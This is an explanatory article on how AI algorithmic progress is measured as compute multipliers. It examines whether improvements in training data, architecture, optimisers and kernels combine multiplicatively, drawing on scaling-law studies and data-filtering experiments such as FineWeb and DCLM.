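# How AI progress divides into separate improvements in data, architecture, optimisers and kernels, and how those improvements combine

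## Background: measuring an improvement by the computation it saves

Artificial intelligence (AI) models improve for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computation, and researchers find ways to get a better model from the same computation. The second is usually called algorithmic progress. A newsletter post published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives its writer's personal view that this name is probably a bit of a misnomer, since better training data may account for most of the progress. The progress consists of many separate changes, such as a cleaner set of training documents, a revised network design, a new rule for adjusting the network, or faster low-level code. Engineers and forecasters often measure each change by the computation it saves, and a common model treats these savings as independent factors that multiply.

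### Training and its cost

Most of the evidence concerns language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and a very large collection of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means better prediction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also gives a more readable version called perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty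 of guessing evenly among seven tokens. After each batch of text, a second calculation finds how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and the software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it.

The unit of cost is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the estimate that most later work uses:

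C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find the adjustments costs about twice as much, another 4. The estimate leaves out a cost that grows with the length of the passage the network reads at once, which is small in wide networks.

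Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, supply a convenient example. Their model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about the budget of an older model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and roughly a fifth of the tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. The same computation produced a better model mainly because the researchers divided it differently between size and data. (Counts of N are not always comparable, incidentally. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and Hoffmann and colleagues included them.)

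### Four places to make a change

Data means the text itself and the way developers select, clean and mix it. Raw web text is full of navigation menus, boilerplate and copies of the same page. A routine improvement is deduplication, in which software finds and removes repeated documents. Training on a repeated page takes as many FLOP per token as training on a new one, and van Duijn and colleagues note that it makes the model more likely to memorise redundant material.

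A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. Nearly all current language models descend from the Transformer, a 2017 design in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens through an operation called attention. Developers usually make much smaller changes, such as switching to rotary embeddings to represent word order, which encode a token's position as an angle of rotation.

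The optimiser is the rule that converts the calculated adjustments into changes to the parameters. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, moves every parameter in proportion to its slope, with one common step size. Adam, a popular alternative, keeps running averages for each parameter and uses them to scale that parameter's step. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam hardly changes the computation needed to process a token, but it saves computation overall because the model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

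A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. Better kernels usually do the same mathematics in less time. FlashAttention, a widely used example, computes attention in blocks so that intermediate results stay in the chip's fast memory, which avoids slow reads and writes to main memory. The number of FLOP in the 6ND formula stays the same, but the hours of chip time fall. Measuring savings in FLOP therefore misses kernel improvements, even though they reduce the cost in dollars.

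### The scaling curve and the compute multiplier

To compare such different changes, researchers rely on a regularity called a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, parameters or data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, and A is a constant. The reducible loss is the part above L∞, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as compute increases. A plot of reducible loss against compute is close to a straight downward line when both axes are logarithmic. The book cautions that this is a local empirical model, reliable over large but finite ranges, with slopes that differ between experimental settings.

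The exponent tends to be small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 per cent, and doubling the compute lowers it by 3.4 per cent. Measuring improvements in compute is appealing because a small change in loss corresponds to a much larger change in compute. A change that cuts the loss by 1 per cent is equivalent to using 22 per cent more compute.

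Now suppose a new method gives, at every budget C, the loss that the old method would have given at m times that budget:

L_new(C) = L_old(m × C)

On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the whole curve shifts left by the same distance. The number m is the compute multiplier, which many papers call the compute-equivalent gain. The newsletter post published by Epoch AI describes the shift in these terms and gives a common definition of effective compute as the multiplier times the physical training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains more simply that better algorithms make a given stock of hardware perform like a larger one.

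Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, illustrates the idea with hypothetical training costs in a 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs 1 million dollars to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a 10-million-dollar model 40 per cent, and a 100-million-dollar model 60 per cent. A 2x multiplier would halve the cost of the 40 per cent model to 5 million dollars and that of the 60 per cent model to 50 million. Amodei says few developers keep the savings, because a more capable model is worth so much. They still spend the 10 million and get a model that would previously have cost 20 million, which would solve about 46 per cent of the tasks if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of training cost.

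A multiplier of 1.2x cuts the computation needed for a given model by a sixth. *Compute Multipliers*, a blog post on the term, argues that a 20 per cent efficiency gain is worth slightly more than owning 20 per cent more chips, because communication between chips means a cluster 20 per cent larger might run only 18 per cent faster.

### How the measure developed

The best-known early measurement comes from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. Hernandez and Brown trained public re-implementations of newer networks until each matched that score, and counted the FLOP used. By 2019 the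 most efficient network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same years.

A compute multiplier such as the 44 depends on how carefully researchers tuned the methods on both sides of the comparison. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which the step size shrinks during training, and this alone often raised their measured gains by a factor of 2 to 4.

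Hernandez and Brown split each gain into two factors, the reduction in passes through the data and the reduction in FLOP per pass. For EfficientNet these were 22 and 2.0, which multiply to 44. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer passes but about 2.6 times as many FLOP per pass, for a net gain of 4.3x. The two factors always multiply to the total gain, because total FLOP is the number of passes times the FLOP per pass. These figures are therefore not evidence that separate improvements multiply.

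Whether the savings from two *inventions* multiply has to be tested, and the same paper gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its most efficient network as of 2018, ShuffleNet, took 25 times less computation to train than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown credit at least 4.3x of that to sparser connections, which leaves at most 5.8x for batch normalisation (a rescaling of the signals inside the network) and residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers) combined. Yet the original batch normalisation paper had reported a 14x saving from that idea alone. The mismatch is weak evidence because that paper used a different target accuracy, but Hernandez and Brown did warn that gains "may compose in a hard to predict, non-linear manner".

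"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" combines the gains from algorithms and hardware by multiplying them. Between 2012 and 2018, the physical compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while algorithms became 25 times more efficient. Together these give a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which is how much the methods of 2012 would have had to be scaled up to match the systems of 2018. The paper describes this part of its analysis as speculative.

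The study counted FLOP, so it left out gains from better kernels, fuller use of the chips and low-precision arithmetic. These gains can be large. Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold fall in the FLOP needed to reach a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, while entrants in the public contest DawnBench cut the cost of reaching the same target 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Faster chips and lower cloud rental prices contributed to the fall in cost, so software doesn't explain the whole gap. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a follow-up study, estimated faster progress than Hernandez and Brown had, and suggested that its method captures improvements in chip makers' code libraries that theirs may miss.

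Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, carried the measure over to techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and record its performance.
2. Record the performance of a model trained with the same C plus the new technique.
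3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match it.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model without the technique would need five times the compute to match one with it, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20, though they ran no experiments and could often extract only a lower bound from published results. They also found that the gain depends heavily on the benchmark. Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics. Each figure therefore applies to one technique on one kind of benchmark, and a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. They did not settle how such gains interact with scale or how far they add up when developers combine them.

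Hernandez and Brown fixed the performance and asked how much compute the new method saves. Davidson and colleagues instead fix the compute and ask how much more the old method would need to match the new method's performance. The two procedures give the same number if the old and new scaling curves are parallel, but may not otherwise.

Amodei's 2025 essay gives an insider's account of how often these gains occur. He writes that every leading AI company regularly discovers many compute multipliers: frequently small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium-sized ones of about 2x, and occasionally a very large one of about 10x. He includes gains from running a model more efficiently on its hardware, which a count of FLOP would not include. He names no examples for each size, and outsiders have little means of checking his account. According to *Compute Multipliers*, Amodei regards Anthropic's unpublished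 multipliers as among its most valuable secrets. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, uses the three sizes to put his own measurements in context but does not independently confirm them.

If the gains multiply, small ones accumulate quickly. Four improvements of 1.2x combine to make about 2x, and thirteen make slightly more than 10x. A company could have one team work on data and another on kernels independently, then multiply their results. This works only if each multiplier keeps its value both when the other changes are in place and when the training run grows. *Compute Multipliers* includes the second condition in its definition, which counts a discovery only if it improves efficiency at all model scales.

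We can't safely assume that the gains from separate improvements multiply, or that each gain stays the same as compute grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of changes on small language models and measured a joint gain of 7.9x, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7x. They also found evidence that the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes from their work that the conventional formula, in which capability is the quality of the algorithms times training compute, is misspecified. But the experiments were small, and a formula that is wrong in general can still be accurate enough over the range that a research team or a forecaster cares about. The open question is how far improvements in data, architecture, optimisers and kernels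 behave as separate factors that people can find independently and then multiply.

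## Why separate gains should multiply

The argument for multiplying gains rests on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the final losses of their training runs, which covered more than 400 models according to *Agentic Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the parameters and training tokens, and E is the floor. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and token count, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

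### Deriving the product rule

Suppose a new architecture makes each parameter worth *a* parameters of the old design, and better data makes each token worth *b* old tokens. The loss is now

L = E + A/(aN)^α + B/(bD)^β

Write N′ for aN, the effective number of parameters, and D′ for bD, the effective number of tokens. In terms of N′ and D′ this is the old formula again. Only the budget differs. A developer with C FLOP can choose any N and D for which 6ND = C, and so can reach any N′ and D′ for which 6N′D′ = abC. Dividing the budget between size and text is therefore the same problem as before, with ab times as much compute to divide. If the developer chooses N and D afresh, the best loss at budget C is

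L_new(C) = L_old(abC)

and the compute multiplier is exactly ab.

In practice researchers see a lower loss and have to infer *a* and *b* from it. Making each parameter worth *a* old ones has the same effect as dividing A by a^α. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) demonstrates this equivalence in a study of miscounted parameters, where multiplying every parameter count by a constant and refitting the formula changed A but left the other fitted values stable. A change that cuts A by 10 per cent therefore has a = 0.9^(−1/0.34), or about 1.36, and a change that cuts B by 10 per cent has b = 0.9^(−1/0.28), or about 1.46. Together they give a multiplier of about 1.99, so the two changes are worth about as much as doubling the compute.

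These figures depend on the exponents. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit to runs on C4, a public collection of web text, in which the two exponents were constrained to be equal and came out at 0.353. With that value, each 10 per cent cut is worth 1.35x and the two together are worth 1.82x. The two fits also give different optimal model sizes for Gopher's budget, 40 billion parameters by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and 70 billion by the C4 fit.

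More generally, the published constants carry over badly to other settings. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) checked them against 29 runs by another group, none of which repeated data, and found they explained only 71.1 per cent of the variation in loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate in compute. These errors matter when converting a loss into values of *a* and *b*, but they don't affect the product rule, because its derivation doesn't use the power law. Any loss that depends only on aN and bD gives the same result, as long as the cost is proportional to N × D.

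### Whether real changes act as factors

The derivation puts both factors in one formula, which assumes that *a* stays the same when the new data is used and that *b* stays the same under the new architecture. Only experiments can show whether this is true.

There is some evidence that improvements behave like factors on N and D. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) used the formula with *a* and *b* to compare five optimisers, in more than 250 training runs on models of about 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted the five constants to the runs with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and then fitted only two numbers for each of the other optimisers, a factor on N and a factor on D. For Muon, a newer optimiser, the factors were 0.96 and 2.08 in one family of models, so a parameter was worth slightly less than under AdamW and a token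 about twice as much, for a multiplier of 2.0. In a second family, trained on different text, Muon's factors were 1.02 and 1.41. The factor on N stayed near 1 for all the optimisers, so switching optimiser seems mainly to change what a token is worth.

Volkova and colleagues also fitted this version to models below 1 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its prediction error was less than half the error from fitting all five constants separately for each optimiser. However, the separate fits matched the observed runs more closely, so the two constant factors are an approximation.

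Two changes that both act on the parameters need a separate test, which model compression provides. Sparsity sets some of a network's parameters to zero, and quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) describes either kind of compression by an effective parameter count, which is N times a factor that falls towards 0 as compression increases. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) trained models of 30 to 200 million parameters with both sparsity and quantisation. Except at 2 bits per parameter, the factor for the combination was close to the product of the separate factors, with errors of around 0.01. They got a similar result when they made the signals inside the network sparse as well as the parameters.

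When sparsity and quantisation are combined, they can cause more error than the sum of their separate errors even if their effects multiply perfectly. If each halves the effective number of parameters, then at α = 0.34 each alone raises the size term of the loss by 27 per cent, and both together raise it by 60 per cent, which is more than the sum of 54 per cent. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) found that the combined error usually does exceed the sum. This is evidence against the product rule only if the excess is larger than the product predicts.

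### Converting a loss into compute

At the best division of the budget, the size term and the text term keep a fixed ratio, so both shrink at the same rate as compute grows. The reducible loss then falls as C^−γ, where

γ = αβ/(α + β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents γ is about 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for a modern Transformer in their own small experiments, which used different text and a different way of cutting it into tokens. A change that lowers the reducible loss by a fraction x has a multiplier of

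m = (1 − x)^(−1/γ)

A 1 per cent cut in reducible loss is equivalent to about 1.11x compute at γ = 0.093 and 1.07x at γ = 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues put the loss floor at 1.9, so a model with a loss of 2.90 has a reducible loss of 1.00. At γ = 0.093, lowering the model's loss to 2.89 is therefore equivalent to an 11 per cent gain in compute. Researchers have to measure losses this precisely to tell a real gain of 1.1x from noise.

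The conversion is also sensitive to the floor. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from published results that the Transformer lowers loss by 4.6 per cent, and converted this into 7.2x compute (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3x to 45.7x). At γ = 0.093, a 4.6 per cent cut in reducible loss would be equivalent to only 1.7x compute. Part of the difference is that Ho and colleagues generally fitted their formulas without a floor, so the 4.6 per cent is a share of the whole loss. For a model with a loss of 2.9 and a floor of 1.9, this would cut the reducible part by about 13 per cent, equivalent to about 4.7x compute.

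### From FLOP to dollars

The multiplier ab counts FLOP, and developers pay for chip time. A simple identity connects the two:

training cost = FLOP needed ÷ (peak rate × utilisation) × price of chip time

The peak rate is the number of FLOP per second a chip could perform if it were never idle, and utilisation is the share of that rate the training run achieves. Suppose a developer repeats Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation and 2 dollars per chip-hour. The run takes about 410,000 chip-hours and costs about 820,000 dollars. If better data halves the FLOP needed and better kernels raise utilisation to 50 per cent, the cost falls by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5, to about 330,000 dollars.

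| Kind of work | Factor it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Training data | FLOP needed, through the worth of each token |
| Architecture | FLOP needed, largely through the worth of each parameter |
| Optimiser | FLOP needed, largely through the worth of each token |
| Kernels and communication between chips | Utilisation |
| Low-precision number formats | Peak rate |
| Chip design and purchasing | Peak rate and price |

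The identity is true by definition, so it can't show that improvements are independent. A single change may alter several factors. A low-precision format raises the peak rate but can also lower the worth of each parameter, as in the compression experiments. Volkova and colleagues found that the optimiser SOAP multiplied the worth of a token by 2.57 in one family of models, but SOAP needs extra work at every training step. When they replaced tokens with running time on eight chips and refitted the formula, SOAP's factor was 1.44. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since running time depends on model size as well as on tokens, and Volkova and colleagues warn that the timings depend heavily on the implementation. Still, a developer who multiplied 2.57 by the gains from other work would probably overestimate the saving in dollars.

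Logarithms turn these products into sums, since log(ab) = log a + log b. A change worth 1.1x is about 0.14 of a doubling. Ten such changes make about 1.4 doublings, or 2.6x, whereas adding ten gains of 10 per cent would give 2x. Errors accumulate in the same way. If each of the ten changes is really worth only 1.05x, the total is 1.6x rather than 2.6x.

When gains multiply, their growth rates add. In Ho and colleagues' model, the growth rate of effective compute due to better methods is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

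### Conditions for multiplication

Multipliers combine this way at every budget only if the changes do not affect the exponents or the floor, and developers retune their settings after each change. The improvements must also not run into a shared limit, and each saving must be counted only once.

A change that alters a scaling exponent has no single multiplier, because the size of the gain depends on the budget. It is unsettled whether optimisers alter the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026) found that some optimisers gave consistently larger exponents in a simplified mathematical model of learning, but they leave open whether the same is true of large language models (*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*).

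A change in the floor, E, causes a similar problem. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), recent studies have shown that most published techniques only shift E and leave the exponent unchanged. If that were literally true, their multipliers would grow with scale. With γ = 0.093, a technique that subtracts 0.01 from the loss at every budget is worth 1.11x when the reducible loss is 1.0 and 3.1x when it has fallen to 0.1. The floor also varies with the text. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for various collections of web text, so a comparison between two datasets can mix a change in the floor with a change in efficiency.

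Retuning matters because an improvement usually moves the best division of the budget. When A alone falls by 10 per cent, the best model at a given budget has about 16 per cent fewer parameters and sees about 19 per cent more tokens. A developer who keeps the old division gets 1.35x instead of 1.36x, but the loss is serious when improvements are large. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 10 and the experimenter never changes N or D. At Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the architecture alone would seem to give 6.2x and the data alone 7.1x, a product of about 45x, while the two together would give 98x. Because the separate tests understated both gains, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the changes reinforce each other.

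Other settings need the same care, above all the step size. For each architecture they compared, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight step sizes at each of 11 model widths and used the results to set the step size for their main runs.

The derivation also lets the developer buy more of either input, and sometimes one of them runs out. If only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens existed, the text term would stay at 0.16, and no improvement in the worth of a parameter could bring the loss below about 1.85. Repeating or paraphrasing text helps, but only up to a point. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a version of the formula in which each repeated or synthetic token counts as a fraction of a fresh one, between 0 and 1. The fraction depends on the size of the model and on how much derived text the developer adds to the fresh text, so *b* is no longer a constant that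 one team can measure once and pass on to the others. (Kernels meet a different limit, because the parts of a training step take times that add up, and speeding up one part leaves the rest as slow as before.)

Double counting is easiest where data and algorithms overlap. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show whether a model needed fewer tokens because the text was better or because the algorithm used it better. Multiplying their figure for data efficiency by a separate estimate for data quality would count some of the progress twice. The same can happen within a company. If one team reports a 1.3x gain from deduplication and another reports a 1.5x gain from a new dataset that is also deduplicated, the combined gain is less than their product, 1.95x.

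### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call these improvements independent may mean that the gains multiply, that the discoveries are uncorrelated, or that separate teams can do the work. Each of these can be true without the others.

Two gains multiply when each change has the same multiplier whether or not the other is present. This doesn't always hold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Adam saves compute on Transformers, while most of the best LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, used other optimisers. An optimiser's multiplier may therefore depend on the architecture. In their joint test, described above, the combined gain was also well below the product of the separate gains.

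Discoveries are uncorrelated when finding one improvement doesn't change the chance of finding another. This affects how predictable progress is. For example, ten teams might each have an even chance of finding a 1.1x improvement this year, with all the gains multiplying. If the discoveries are uncorrelated, there is about a two-in-three chance that four to six teams succeed, for a total gain of 1.5x to 1.8x. If they all depend on one common cause, such as a large new supply of compute for experiments, the teams might either all fail, for no gain, or all succeed, for a gain of 2.6x. The gains multiply in both cases, but a forecaster who assumed uncorrelated discoveries would be far too confident in the second.

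Whether two gains multiply doesn't depend on whether the teams behind them can work independently. For example, a new optimiser may halve the FLOP needed for training but run slowly until somebody writes a kernel for it. The kernel engineers can't finish until the optimiser's design has settled, but the saving in FLOP and the rise in utilisation still multiply. Two other teams may develop rival ways of representing word order without ever speaking to each other, but a model that needs only one of them will get only one of the gains.

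## Training data

Work on training data changes *b*, the number of old tokens that one new token is worth. Most of the public evidence comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web snapshots dating back to 2007. Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from it and built DCLM, a testbed in which researchers change the data and keep the training recipe fixed. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) ran similar experiments while building FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

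### From web pages to tokens

Text extraction separates the readable text of a page from its HTML code. Common Crawl supplies extracted text, but it still includes many menus, from which a model learns little. When Li and colleagues extracted the text again with better software, the CORE score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 20.7 to 24.5. CORE averages results on 22 language tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

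Deduplication saves computation on repeated pages, but developers can remove too much. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates (documents at least 75 per cent similar) across all 96 snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. This deleted up to 90 per cent of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, yet models trained on the result hardly improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of pages that remained were worse than the deleted ones, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

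Filtering removes poor documents. Simple rules identify some of them, such as pages where few lines end in punctuation. Penedo and colleagues' three best rules removed about 22 per cent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 per cent.

Trained classifiers have a larger effect. Li and colleagues used fastText, a lightweight program that sorts documents by their words and short phrases, to keep the 10 per cent of pages that most resembled a set of good examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pages scored 41.0 on CORE when the examples were instruction-and-answer pairs and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, but 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the grades. Keeping only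 pages graded 3 or higher reduced FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens.

Developers often mix web text with other sources, such as Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding these sources raised the CORE score of models trained on C4, the older web corpus, by 2.2 points, but lowered the score of models trained on their own filtered corpus by 1.2 points. Filtering and mixing are therefore partly substitutes, and multiplying their separate gains would overstate the combined gain.

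The order of the training text also matters. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on general web text and then on 4 million tokens from a target domain, such as mathematics or code. Mixing general text into the second stage helped as much as having 1.09 to 1.87 times as many target tokens, depending on the domain. The benefit largely disappeared in related runs that put most of the target text in the first stage.

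When good text is scarce, developers can use a model to paraphrase existing pages or write new ones, or they can train on the same pages several times. Repeated or model-written tokens generally improve the trained model less than fresh ones.

### Why data gains are hard to measure

Researchers can compare two architectures by their loss on the same text, but two corpora are harder to compare because the lowest achievable loss differs between them. A model trained on a corpus full of boilerplate would reach a low loss on that corpus because boilerplate is easy to predict, but it would still be a poor model.

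If both models are tested on a third text, the result still depends on which text is chosen, because each model does best on text like its training data. Penedo and colleagues found that the model trained on FineWeb generally had lower perplexity on broad web text and Reddit, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu tended to do better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code.

Studies of data therefore use benchmark scores, which are noisier, and a corpus may happen to suit the benchmark. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each. Moving from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) from 33 to 37 per cent and on ARC (school science questions) from 46 to 57 per cent. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best corpus, needed 300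 billion, so a FineWeb-Edu token is worth about eight Matrix tokens for answering exam questions. But it is worth less than one token of ordinary FineWeb for predicting Reddit posts.

Leaked test questions do not seem to explain such gains. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU questions from their corpus and retrained the model, its score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. But their classifier favours text in a question-and-answer style, and removing overlapping passages cannot correct for that.

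### Controlled comparisons

Li and colleagues report scores for a 7-billion-parameter model trained separately on two filtered corpora, and for two models from Meta.

| Model and data | Tokens (trillions) | CORE | MMLU | Average of 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 | 38.7 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| 7B, FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| 7B, DCLM | 0.14 | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
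| 7B, DCLM | 0.28 | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.1 |
| 7B, DCLM with code and mathematics | 2.6 | 57.1 | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 57.6 | 66.2 | 46.3 |

Training on 0.14 trillion DCLM tokens produced better scores on all three measures than training on twice as many FineWeb-Edu tokens. If FineWeb-Edu's scores kept rising at the same rate with each doubling of tokens, matching the 0.14-trillion-token DCLM run would take 2.1 to 3.2 times as many tokens, depending on the measure.

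Four of the older corpora scored closer together, from 34.2 (C4) to 36.9 (RefinedWeb) on CORE at 138 billion tokens each. Doubling the tokens adds 3.2 to 4.8 points in the table, so the 2.7-point gap is equivalent to having 1.5x to 1.8x the data. Filtering a copy of RefinedWeb with the best classifier brought the score to 41.0, which by the same rough conversion is equivalent to training on 2.7x to 4.4x as many C4 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite a literature estimate of 3x or less for gains from data selection, which is broadly in line with these figures, but they considered it too uncertain to include in their totals.

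Li and colleagues' headline claims are larger. They say their best model performs similarly to Llama 3 8B on the 53 tasks with 6.6x less training compute, and that a model they trained on 0.28 trillion tokens beats Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with 7x less compute. These claims compare finished models, so they include differences in training recipe as well as in data. For example, their largest run added extra mathematics data near the end and averaged the parameters of two versions of the model.

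The estimated saving also depends on the test. The smaller DCLM model leads Llama 2 on MMLU, roughly ties with it on CORE and trails it on the 53-task average, so the saving on that average must be less than 7x. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on their corpus are weaker at code and mathematics. If a third of a rival model's training tokens are code, a general-knowledge test will capture little of what the model learned from them. For general benchmarks, the controlled figures of about 2x to 4x are a better estimate of filtering's contribution.

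Testing a corpus takes a lot of compute, which limits how fast developers can improve it. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 1,200 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Wang and colleagues' shorter test trains a nearly finished model on 10 billion more tokens, 30 per cent of them from the candidate text. This takes about 110 hours, so a team can test about eleven candidates in the time one full run takes. They used the test to choose examples for a fastText classifier, then used the classifier to filter FineWeb down to about 1 trillion English tokens. In training runs of 100 billion tokens, 1.2-billion-parameter models did better when trained on this corpus than on other filtered versions of FineWeb.

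Small tests are useful only if their results hold in larger runs. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of building a corpus and found that scores from models with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from 400-million-parameter models and 0.98 with scores from 2.8-billion-parameter models. Wang and colleagues found a case in which an early result did not hold. FineWeb-Edu was ahead of FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after 8 billion tokens, but FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag and two similar tests after 380 billion. Li and colleagues also report that improvements in data are largely independent of training settings such as the step size, which supports treating data as a separate factor.

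### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large share of the progress that forecasters call algorithmic, meaning whatever is left after they account for compute, comes from data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model with an architecture and training setup practically identical to those of Llama 2, from 2023. He attributes Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to a larger corpus aimed much more closely at the skills that benchmarks measure. He suspects that Llama 2 would do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. He also cites spending on data labelling, where Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around 1 billion dollars, most of it, as far as he can tell, from large AI developers.

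Millidge concedes that he offers little detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would test each combination of old and new training recipes and old and new data at a fixed compute budget. Patel and Han have since run a small experiment of this kind in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, and credit data with the larger gain.

Much of the apparent improvement in training data may come from using data better. OpenWebText, a public corpus from 2019, holds about 9 billion tokens, so a 138-billion-token run would go through it 15 times. A larger scrape of the same average quality would improve the model by avoiding those repeats. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from Kaplan and colleagues' division of the compute budget between model size and training tokens to Hoffmann and colleagues' gave a gain of about 3.7x at 2023 compute levels, without changing the text. Changing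 an optimiser setting can also look like a gain in data. Kotha and Liang found that shrinking the step size only in the last tenth of training, instead of throughout, made each token of mathematics text worth 28 times as much.

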